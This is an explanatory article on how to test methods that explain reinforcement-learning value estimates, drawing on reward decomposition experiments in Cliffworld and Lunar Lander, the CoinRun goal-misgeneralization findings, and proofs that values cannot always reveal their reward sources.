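# Testing explanations of value estimates in environments with known reward sources

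## Value estimates, their reward sources, and tests with a known answer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings, called the environment. Many agents have a part called the critic, which takes in the current situation and outputs a value estimate, a single number for the total reward the agent can expect from then on. This number combines all the expected rewards, near and distant, without showing how much each one contributes.

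Researchers have proposed many methods for identifying which rewards a value estimate comes from and how much each contributes. These methods are hard to check in most environments because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can check them in environments where the experimenter placed the rewards or can calculate each reward's exact contribution.

### From rewards to a value estimate

A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as where the agent is and what is around it. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step further off is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps further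 off by γ², and so on.

Take an agent that walks a path of three steps, with γ = 0.9. On the first step it picks up a coin that pays 2. The second step pays nothing. On the third it reaches a gem that pays 10, and the walk ends. The value of the starting state is

2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1

of which the coin supplies 2 and the gem 8.1.

The general definition, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out along with its consequences, is the same sum averaged over chance:

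V_π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order, and E_π is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows policy π. The subscript is there because a state's value is defined only for a given policy. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

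The sum has a useful property. Everything after the first reward is just the value of the next state, s′, discounted once, which gives the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = E_π[r + γV_π(s′)]

In the example, the state just after the coin has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The starting state is therefore worth 2 + 0.9 × 9, which is 10.1 again.

A critic is a table or a neural network that learns to output such values. It could wait until each walk ends and average the totals. Many critics bootstrap instead: after every step, the training rule moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the critic is a table that starts at zero, and each update goes the whole way to its target. The three estimates then develop like this:

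| After walk | Start | After the coin | Before the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9 | 10 |

The gem's reward moves back one state per walk and reaches the start on the third walk. The update there uses a coin worth 2 and a value of 9 from the critic's own table. The table doesn't record that the 9 came from the gem. A ring worth 9 on the next step would have produced the same entry, and so would a reward of 4.5 followed by one of 5.

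### The right total from the wrong parts

A reward source is any object, event or rule in the environment that gives reward. A value attribution is a statement of how much each source contributes to a value estimate. A source's component value is its correct contribution under a given policy. At the start of the walk, the component values are 2 for the coin and 8.1 for the gem.

Swapping the two attributions, so that the coin gets 8.1 and the gem gets 2, still gives a total of 10.1. So does giving the coin 10.1 and the gem 0, or the coin 30 and the gem −19.9. The total gives one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many splits satisfy it. A method built so that its attributions always add up to the critic's output will pass this check even if it divides that output badly.

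Actions can have similar Q-values even when the rewards behind them differ. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly down a route with four coins worth 1 each or up a route with one treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The first comes from several small early rewards and the second from a single late one. Towers, Du and colleagues retrain the agent to output its next several expected rewards separately. On the coin-and-gem walk, such an agent would output 2, 0 and 8.1. These add up to the ordinary value, but the total is not enough to recover them. The list shows when rewards are expected but not what they come from, so a reader still has to know that the gem is at the third step.

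Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the value estimate by type of reward, with a separate Q-value for each type. Both approaches change how the agent learns. Post-hoc explanation is harder because the agent is already trained and its critic has only produced totals.

The source of a value matters even when the total is right, because it determines how the value should change when the environment does. For example, if a key gives no reward and opening a door gives 10, an agent that holds the key and will open the door on its third step has a value of 8.1, all of it from the door. A critic that had learned to attach 8.1 to the key itself would output the same number. If the door is blocked, the output of a critic that tracks the door drops to zero, while the output of one that tracks the key stays at 8.1.

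In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where chests outnumbered keys two to one. Opening a chest gave a reward and used up a key. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. This behaviour doesn't establish what the critic had learned, but it does show that training does not always separate means from ends. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent rewarded for keys as well as chests would act much like one rewarded only for chests. Their behaviour would differ clearly only where keys are plentiful, as with 10 keys and 3 chests, because the agent rewarded for keys would make long detours to collect surplus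 ones.

Even a slight confusion of reward with value can do great harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that mix up the reward of a state with its value, as can happen when a system infers people's goals from their choices. In their example, an agent passes through an intermediate state, with a reward of -1, to reach a goal with a large reward M, then waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose a mistaken reward function gives M/20 for being in the intermediate state. If the wait is long enough, the best plan under that function is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of -1 per step, the worst possible average. They built the example to be this sensitive, and their theorem covers only that example, but it shows that rewarding a useful step can do more than mild harm.

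### Explanations that answer a different question

Value attribution traces a value estimate to rewards the agent has yet to collect. It is easily confused with attribution to input features, which traces the estimate to parts of the image or list of numbers the network currently receives. Suppose the gem lies round a corner, out of sight from the start of the walk. A map of influential pixels might highlight only the pattern on the floor, because the network recognises the place by that pattern. The map could be accurate even though 8.1 of the 10.1 comes from the gem. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that much earlier work on explaining agents identified what in the present scene drives an action but left out what the agent expects the action to achieve.

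Credit for past actions is a separate quantity, which measures how much each earlier move contributed to the agent getting the gem. It depends on a baseline policy, the behaviour each move is compared with. If an agent moving at random from the second state would have reached the gem half the time, the correct move there earned 5 of the gem's 10 points. If the baseline would always have reached the gem, the move earned nothing.

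### Planted sources and decoys

The total cannot confirm an attribution, so we need evidence from outside the critic. A planted reward source is one whose location and size the experimenter set or knows exactly. If the coin and the gem are planted, we know that attributing 8.1 to the coin is wrong, because the coin gives a single reward of 2. In a small environment, the experimenter can also calculate every component value of a policy exactly, which gives a ground-truth decomposition.

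Experimenters also add decoys, which are visible features without reward, such as a glass bead beside the gem, to see whether a method wrongly credits them. But a decoy may still influence the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and in many cases then trained them again on a different object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Retrained agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when those features were not part of the second. Anyone who knew only the second reward rule would have taken the first goal's shape for a decoy with no influence on the agent.

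Language models acting as agents show a related weakness. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal in every trial, but goal-like objects with no use in the task also influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the instructions in the prompt.

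When a method attributes a value estimate to a decoy, the method may be wrong, or the agent's estimate may really depend on the decoy. Knowing the reward rule isn't enough to tell which. A counterfactual edit can test this by changing the decoy, holding the rest of the state fixed, and checking whether the network's output changes.

### Three standards of correctness

The phrase "the right answer" can therefore mean three things, and a test has to choose among them.

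The simplest known answer is the reward rule, which lists what gives reward and how much. On the walk, the coin gives 2 and the gem gives 10. An attribution that gave the gem five times the coin's share would match the rule but misstate the value, because discounting reduces the gem's contribution to 8.1, about four times the coin's 2.

The exact component values for the agent's policy also depend on timing and behaviour. If the agent continues to the gem only half the time and otherwise stops after the coin, the gem's component value at the start falls to 4.05 and the total to 6.05, even though the rule has not changed. Learned components can also differ from these values, for instance when the agent follows a different policy after training.

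The trained critic's output can depend on features other than those identified by the reward rule or the exact component values. The clearest case comes from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in a platform game named CoinRun. In training, the coin always stood at the far right of the level, next to a wall. It gave a reward of 10 and nothing else gave any reward, so the coin is the only source under the reward rule, and under the exact component values it accounts for all of the agent's value on those levels. The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

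The explanation "the value comes from the coin" therefore correctly describes the game's reward but misdescribes how the network estimates value. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The critic's estimate was then a wrong forecast of reward, which raises the question of how to score an explanation of a wrong estimate.

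Even a correct account of the critic may not explain what the agent does, because in the CoinRun agents a separate component, the actor, chooses the actions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Such a mismatch is less likely in an agent that acts greedily on its own Q-values, since it uses those values to choose its actions. Its Q-values can still differ from what later happens to it. Yau and colleagues list several ordinary causes, including chance in the environment, changes between training and testing, and biases in the learning method.

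Planting the rewards determines the reward rule and, in a small enough environment, the component values. Experimenters still have to intervene on the network or its input to find out what the critic depends on. In the standard vocabulary, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses, an explanation is "faithful" if it accurately reflects how a model reasons and "plausible" if it convinces people. An explanation can be either without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents the model. This may be the worst combination, because the judge will rely on the explanation. The coin in CoinRun is a milder example, since almost anyone watching the trained agent run to the coin would accept that its critic valued coins.

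Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation, or compare it with one that people wrote. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation may score well on these measures whether or not it is faithful. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences to three choices involved in every such test: which comparisons to run, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Two teams that choose differently can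 rank the same two explanations in opposite orders even if neither has made a mistake.

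## Cliffworld and Lunar Lander: learned reward components checked against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues used Cliffworld, a small grid game, to test reward decomposition, in which the critic outputs a separate Q-value for each type of reward instead of a single total. The game's rules are known, so a computer can calculate these values exactly for any policy.

A cell of the grid can contain a cliff, a monster, gold bars or a treasure chest. The agent loses 10 points at a cliff and gains 10 for gold, 1 for an empty chest and 15 for a full one. The penalty for the monster is 2 points according to a figure caption in the paper and 20 according to its text. An episode (one run of the game) ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a chest. The agent moves one cell at a time in any of four directions and stays in place if it walks into the edge of the grid. The best policy goes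 around and along a range of cliffs to the full chest and avoids the monster.

At every step the agent receives four rewards, one each for cliff, gold, monster and treasure, and most of them are zero. The critic has four Q-values to match. Under any one policy, they add up exactly:

Q(s, a) = Q_cliff(s, a) + Q_gold(s, a) + Q_monster(s, a) + Q_treasure(s, a)

This holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But all four components have to describe the same future behaviour, and not every learning rule ensures this.

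### Which action comes next

The paper compares three learning rules, all of which bootstrap. After each step, the rule moves the estimate for component c towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received and s′ is the next state. The rules differ only in a′, the action they assume for the next state. Suppose the agent can go left from there for gold or right for treasure, and the critic has these estimates:

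| Next action | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Right | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Under Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), the target for each component uses whichever action is best for that component. The gold target uses the 8 from going left, and the treasure target uses the 12 from going right. These add up to 20, a total that neither action gives.

Under drSARSA, every component uses the action the agent takes next. The agent usually goes right, which has the higher total, but it sometimes explores by acting at random and may then go left.

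Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) finds the action with the highest total value, then uses that action for every component. Here the action is "right", so the gold target uses 0 and the treasure target uses 12.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, not to provide explanations. A component often depends on only a few features of the state, so a network can learn it more easily than the total. Their agent achieved above-human scores in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, but they stated that acting on the summed components does not generally give the best policy. They also tried a version that computes every component as if the agent will move at random from then on. Those components do add up correctly, but to the value of a random policy. This version outperformed the usual one in a task where the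 agent collects five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, so an agent can perform well using components that don't predict the rewards it will actually receive.

The idea behind drSARSA comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which divided an agent into subagents, each with its own reward. The paper showed that this kind of update leads to the best overall policy, while separate Q-learning for each subagent, as in HRA, leads to a worse one. However, drSARSA's values can make explanations misleading because they describe the exploring policy, and people usually run the trained agent without exploration. In Cliffworld, the agent still took a random action 10% of the time at the end of training. Beside a cliff, it therefore had a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping over the edge, an expected loss of 0.25 points on that step alone. An explanation would then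 list a cliff penalty for a route on which the greedy agent never falls. Exploring less doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn their values.

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that, with probability one, each component converges to its exact value under the optimal policy. The theorem covers tabular critics and requires the agent to update every table entry infinitely often, with learning rates that have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

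Convergence was easier to prove for the total than for the components. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues had already shown in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a rule of this kind reaches the best overall policy if every component sees the full state. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on each update bringing the estimates closer, on average, to a fixed target. Early in training, the components have no fixed target, because a small change in the total can switch the best action and so change what every component should predict. After a finite number of updates, the total is accurate enough that the best action stops changing. Each component is then learning the value of one unchanging policy, so the usual proof applies.

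A later paper seems to contradict this. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence of the total for a wider family of algorithms, but add that a single component does not "represent any specific semantics such as expected return". Their reason is that a component does not satisfy a Bellman equation of its own. That is true of the equation in which each component picks its own best action. But once the overall best action has settled, each component does satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation for the resulting policy π:

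Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′))]

The solution is the expected discounted reward of type c, so it has a clear meaning. The remark is still a fair warning about interpreting components during training.

### Learned values against exact ones

The researchers used neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA, called drDQN and drDSARSA. Each reward type had a network whose input marked the agent's cell and whose four outputs were the Q-values of the four moves. With one input per cell and no hidden layer, each network worked much like a table. The discount factor was 0.99.

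At points throughout training, they extracted the agent's greedy policy and held it fixed. They calculated that policy's exact component values from the rules of the game by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to each component. Then they averaged the absolute differences between the learned and exact values.

The deviation measures how accurate the learned components are for the agent's current policy, regardless of how well that policy plays. An agent that always walks off a cliff could still have a deviation of zero if its cliff component correctly predicted the fall.

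drDQN and drDSARSA learned the optimal policy, and their deviation fell to nearly zero. HRA did not learn the optimal policy, and its deviation stayed large. Results were similar when the researchers added random noise to the agent's movements.

The paper warns that drDSARSA's components can give counterintuitive explanations, but in Cliffworld they were about as accurate as drDQN's, which is better than the argument about exploration would suggest. The average may partly hide the problem, since an error limited to the cliff component in cells beside a cliff would have little effect on an average over the whole grid. On this evidence, the theorem supports drQ over drSARSA more strongly than the measurements do.

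### Stuck below the treasure

In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right into the wall until the episode ended. Moving up would have won the treasure.

The reason was visible in the components, where HRA's treasure estimates were similar to the other agents', but it also predicted gold for each of the three moves that didn't end the episode. The paper shows these estimates in a chart. The numbers below are only an illustration, calculated from the game's rewards and discount factor.

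Moving up ends the episode and is worth 15, all of it from treasure. If the agent hits the wall instead, the treasure component is calculated as if the agent will move up on the next step, which gives 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, only 0.15 less. The gold component is calculated as if the agent will collect the gold instead, so any gold estimate above 0.15 makes hitting the wall look better than taking the treasure. If the gold were five steps away after the wasted step, its component would be 0.99⁵ × 10 = 9.51, and the total for hitting the wall would be 24.36. Even gold 400 steps away would add 0.18, which is still above 0.15.

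On the next step, the agent is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it makes the same choice and never collects the gold or the treasure. The exact value of both components is therefore zero, but the learned values in this illustration are 9.51 and 14.85.

Laroche and colleagues had described this kind of trap two years before and named it an attractor. In their simplest example, an agent can complete one task for a reward r₁, complete another for r₂, or stay put, and completing either task ends the episode. The components for staying put add up to γ(r₁ + r₂). With two rewards of 10 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying put scores 18 and completing a task scores 10. Because there is no tie to break, making the agent act a little randomly doesn't help.

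Attractors also appeared in a maze game with fruit to eat and ghosts to avoid. An agent trained with HRA's rule and a discount factor of 0.9 went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same rule produced nearly optimal play, because future rewards that the agent would never collect counted for much less. An agent trained with a rule like drQ's played nearly as well at 0.9. So HRA can be a reasonable way to train an agent in some games, even though its components remain unreliable forecasts.

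Juozapaitis and colleagues say that HRA's explanations can be misleading, which is right if a reader takes them as predictions. But the HRA agent chooses its moves by adding up these components, so the explanation "it hits the wall because of the gold estimate" is wrong only about how much gold the agent will get. It accurately describes how the agent decides, and it let the researchers find the fault.

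### Explaining a choice between two actions

A list of component values explains one action. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the second action's component values from the first's and call the result a reward difference explanation. A positive difference is a reason for the preferred action, and a negative one is a reason against it.

With many reward types, the list gets long, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the critical reasons. Suppose an agent landing a spacecraft prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing, with these invented differences:

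| Reward type | Firing minus doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Lower speed | +6 |
| Distance to the landing pad | +4 |
| Leg contact with the ground | +1 |
| Tilt | −7 |
| Fuel | −1 |

Firing the engine is better by 3 overall, although the reasons against it add up to 8. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of reasons in favour that adds up to more than 8. Speed alone gives 6, but speed and distance together give 10, so the set contains those two and leaves out leg contact.

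The negative part shows why both reasons are necessary. Without distance, the smaller one, only the 6 from speed would remain. Tilt alone, at 7, is the smallest set of opposing reasons whose total exceeds 6, so fuel is left out too. The explanation is now that the agent fires the engine because of speed and distance, and that it needs both reasons because of tilt. If the preferred action is better on every reward type, both the positive and negative sets are empty.

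The explanations are calculated directly from the learned components, so any errors in the components carry over. In the example with the HRA agent below the treasure, the learned value of hitting the wall is 9.51 higher than that of moving up for gold and 0.15 lower for treasure. The minimal explanation would be short and clear, with gold as the reason for hitting the wall and treasure as the reason against, even though the agent would never collect the gold.

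*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), by a team that overlapped with the Cliffworld team, tested whether such explanations helped 124 non-experts understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Some participants saw bars for the predicted rewards of each type, some saw maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

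### Lunar Lander, where nobody calculated the exact values

Lunar Lander is a computer game in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Its states include continuous quantities such as position, speed and angle, so Juozapaitis and colleagues could not check the components as they had in Cliffworld. They split the reward into eight types. Four come from the task: a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing safely, and the fuel costs of the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which the game's designers added to guide learning. They depend on the lander's angle, its speed, its distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

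The drDQN and drDSARSA agents learned to land consistently. Their components suggested that they chose their actions based almost entirely on the shaping rewards. Near the landing pad, where the researchers expected the risk of a crash to matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance from the pad. This is useful for a designer to know, since the shaping rewards are only there to help the agent learn the real task. But the agent hadn't necessarily learned the wrong thing, because slowing down and approaching the pad also avoids a crash, and the shaping rewards reward that sooner than the landing bonus does.

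The HRA agent got worse as training went on and learned to crash, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. Its components assigned a higher value to doing nothing than to firing the engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Each component was optimised on its own, so a component that contained only penalties scored better when the episode was short.

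The researchers also noticed that HRA gave very large positive values to reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They traced this to Adam, the standard algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, which could produce small positive values early in training. Bootstrapping then fed those values back into the training targets, and the error grew. The error would have been hard to spot in an ordinary critic because it would have been added into the total.

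The reward rule can provide a partial check even where exact values are unavailable, because a component made up only of penalties can never have a value above zero. Fuel is a clearer example than speed. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a public version of the game with separate rewards, sets the upper limit of both fuel rewards at zero and leaves the shaping reward unbounded in both directions. In the standard game, the speed component can have either sign, because Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation describes a reward that rises when the lander slows down and falls when it speeds up. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator, so their version may have differed.

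### Large value, little influence

The same problem appeared in a different kind of agent. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) added reward components to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to fire an engine. In their version, SAC-D, all the components predict rewards under the same policy, as in drQ. Even so, once the agent had learned to land, its value for the crash penalty tended to drift above and below zero. Capping this component at zero made its predictions easier to interpret, and the agent landed as well as before.

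Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. SAC-D takes all its components from the critic with the lower total, which keeps them consistent with one another. Suppose one critic predicts −5 for crashing and 20 for landing, a total of 15, and the other predicts −2 and 16, a total of 14. SAC-D uses the second critic's components. Taking the lower number for each component would give −5 and 16, a total of 11, which neither critic predicted.

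Components can also be harder to learn than their sum. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, SAC-D did much worse than the ordinary algorithm because its component estimates had large errors for the rare episodes that ended early. The researchers suspect that the ordinary critic was less affected because the penalty for movement and the reward for progress partly cancel in the total. A method for balancing the training of the components fixed the problem, and the improved SAC-D slightly outperformed the ordinary algorithm across eight environments. But it was slower, running 26 training steps per second on one walking task, compared with 174 for the ordinary algorithm.

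The paper's most important point for value attribution is that a component can make up most of a value and hardly affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent gets a bonus worth 50 whatever it does, and a progress reward worth 2 if it turns left and 5 if it turns right. The total is 52 for left and 55 for right. The bonus supplies more than 90% of either value, but the agent would still turn right without it. Explaining where the value comes from is therefore different from explaining why the agent turned right. A reward difference explanation does only the latter, because the 50 cancels in the subtraction.

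MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by removing it from the total and calculating how much this changes the direction and size of the next improvement to the action:

influence of component i = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇Q is the gradient of the total with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is the size of the improvement step. Since the total is a weighted sum, the difference inside the bars is the gradient of component i times its weight. A component's influence therefore grows with how steeply it changes with the action, and a component with a high but constant value has none.

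This measures how steeply a component's value changes at the current action, but it doesn't identify which component prevails. If the current action is where the total value peaks, the components' slopes sum to zero, so if only two components vary with the action, they have equal influence in opposite directions.

In Lunar Lander, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. This agrees with the findings of Juozapaitis and colleagues, although the algorithm here was different and the controls were continuous. The landing bonus had almost no influence in the earliest part of training.

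These experiments had no known correct answer for influence, but the researchers tested one diagnosis by acting on it. In a game where a two-legged robot must cross obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the robot often stood still. The researchers inferred that the penalty was discouraging it from trying to walk. When they started training with the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robots made significantly more progress early on. This is better evidence than a plausible chart because the improvement is what they would expect if the diagnosis were correct.

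To check the values themselves, they compared the agent's predictions with the rewards it went on to collect. Most components in Lunar Lander matched well. The landing component was accurate until touchdown, then went flat while the actual discounted reward kept rising. The game waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing bonus, and nothing in the agent's input changes during the wait, so the network had no information about how much time had passed.

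The researchers added an input that counted the steps since the lander had stopped moving. They trained new networks to predict the landing reward with and without this input, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The typical error fell from 5.61 without the input to 1.05 with it, and the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.521 to 0.996.

Collected rewards are a weaker reference than the exact values in Cliffworld because they vary by chance and cover only the actions the agent took. An explanation of why the agent preferred firing the engine to doing nothing also depends on the value of doing nothing, which rewards collected after firing can't confirm.

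### Adding the time of each reward

A component value measures how much reward the agent expects from one source, but not when it expects to receive it. The gem in the earlier example contributes 8.1 whether it gives a reward of 10 on the third step or 8.1 immediately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) breaks predictions down to show how much of each reward type the agent should expect at each future step, or how likely a particular event is at that step.

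The learning rule builds predictions for long horizons from those for short ones. The network learns the one-step prediction directly from what happens next, the two-step prediction from the one-step prediction in the next state, and so on. On the coin-and-gem walk, it would first learn that the gem comes one step after the last state, then two steps after the state before that, and finally three steps after the start. Unlike in ordinary bootstrapping, no prediction serves as its own target. The network can also learn about actions that the policy would not choose, which makes it possible to compare the expected consequences of two actions.

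The paper tests this on Taxi, a small grid game in which the agent picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. As in Cliffworld, the researchers could calculate the exact answers. Even an exact check can mislead if researchers report only the average error, because people using such a method read explanations of individual decisions. A low average error, such as the near-zero deviation in Cliffworld, does not guarantee that a particular explanation is right.

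### What the agents already knew

All these agents received their rewards in labelled parts. In Cliffworld, the environment gave the agent separate reward values for gold and treasure after every step. The critic had to learn how those rewards added up over time, but not which sources they came from. The low deviation of drDQN therefore shows that a critic can learn accurate components when it trains on them, but not that anyone could recover those components from a critic trained only on the total.

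The agent's input in Cliffworld was also just its position. It contained no decoys or features that happened to appear wherever the treasure did, so the treasure component had little opportunity to depend on the wrong feature. The CoinRun critic responded to the end of the level instead of the coin, and a component of it labelled "coin" could have had the same fault. A component's label identifies the reward it was trained to predict but doesn't show which input features it uses.

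More recent work still starts from known components. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of a reward function and rewrites it to return each component separately. This saves the designer some work, but the components still come from the code. Other researchers use components mainly to improve training. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) splits a robot's critic into one part for the task and another for grasping, to make training on noisy real-world observations easier. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) gives each intermediate goal its own value and adds these values along the route.

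*Strategy Masking* (2025) changes the weights of the components after training, which can change the agent's behaviour without retraining it. For example, setting a component's weight to zero stops it from affecting the agent's choices. But as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, component values describe what to expect under the policy the agent has learned. If new weights change the agent's behaviour, the old component values are no longer correct for it.

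The temporal method comes closest to explaining an existing agent, because it trains its predictors after the policy is finished and doesn't change the policy. Someone must still specify which rewards or events to predict, and the predictors learn about them from further play. They describe what the policy will bring about. If the agent's original critic had valued the treasure cell for an irrelevant reason, the new predictors would still forecast the treasure correctly and would not reveal the critic's mistake. Some methods try to learn the components from the total reward without specified sources, which is a harder problem than any of these agents had to solve.

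## A chain with two equally good routes: when the value does not determine the source

Unlike the agents in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander, most critics learn only from the total reward, so anyone explaining one after training has to work backwards from its output to the sources of reward. Yau and colleagues prove that no method can always do this. Their example is a small chain of decisions with two routes from the start, each ending in a reward of 2.

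Without discounting, the start is worth 2 whatever the agent means to do:

| Agent's plan | Value from upper ending | Value from lower ending | Value of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the upper route | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the lower route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A method that used all of an agent's value estimates to identify the ending it was heading for would have to give the same answer for these three agents, because their estimates are identical, and it could be right about only one. Adding a map of the chain and the reward rule would not help, because those are also the same for all three. The Q-values of the two first moves would not help either, because both are 2. A greedy agent has to break this tie using some rule that the values don't contain.

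### How far the theorem reaches

The abstract of Yau and colleagues' paper describes the result as a proof that "general methods for post-hoc explanations of this nature are impossible". One of its conference reviewers saw only a single counterexample and asked how it could show that such explanations are never possible. One counterexample can't show that, but it is enough to refute a method that is supposed to work for every agent. Other agents may be easy to explain. For example, if the lower ending gave a reward of 1, anyone with the map could work out that a greedy agent with accurate values would go up.

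Value estimates can in fact reveal a good deal about the environment. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to find the value of the next state, assuming that actions have predictable results and that the rewards and discount factor are known:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ

On the coin-and-gem walk, this gives (10.1 − 2) / 0.9 = 9 for the first step. Only the state just after the coin has that value, so the step must lead there. If any two states differ in value by more than 1 and γ is 0.9, the method still finds the right next state as long as the estimates are off by less than about 0.24.

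But the formula can't distinguish states that have the same value. If each route in the chain has a state halfway along, both states are worth 2. Adamczyk suggests using several critics trained on different rewards, since the true next state has to fit all the critics. A second critic that had learned rewards of 2 on the upper route and 5 on the lower would separate the two halfway states.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a finite environment without chance, the Q-values, policy and rewards for a single generic reward function are enough to recover every transition. "Generic" excludes coincidences such as two endings that give exactly the same reward. These would almost never occur if rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range, but people tend to design games with round numbers and symmetrical layouts. Chance makes recovery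 harder. In a four-room grid, one goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when moves were predictable, but the researchers used 4 goals when the agent could be pushed by wind and 20 when it could be teleported.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because they recover where each action leads, which is already known in the chain. The values don't determine which of two equally good actions the agent will take.

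### What other evidence can add

The policy shows which ending the value comes from. An investigator who sees the agent go up at the fork knows that its value comes from the upper ending, and can use a simulator to trace the agent's route in a larger environment. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) run the policy forward through a model of the environment and translate the states it passes through into terms such as "next to the monster". They can also simulate an alternative that the user asks about and list the differences. One version of the method follows only the most probable path, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* criticises because it may omit many of the possible outcomes. For an agent that goes up 60% of the time, that version would always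 leave out the lower ending.

Without a simulator, the policy may reveal how the environment works, but only for some agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals. The choices of an agent that is good only at immediate goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that even the best actions for every possible reward on states and actions fit more than one set of transition probabilities. An agent trained only to walk the chain gives far less information than either paper assumes.

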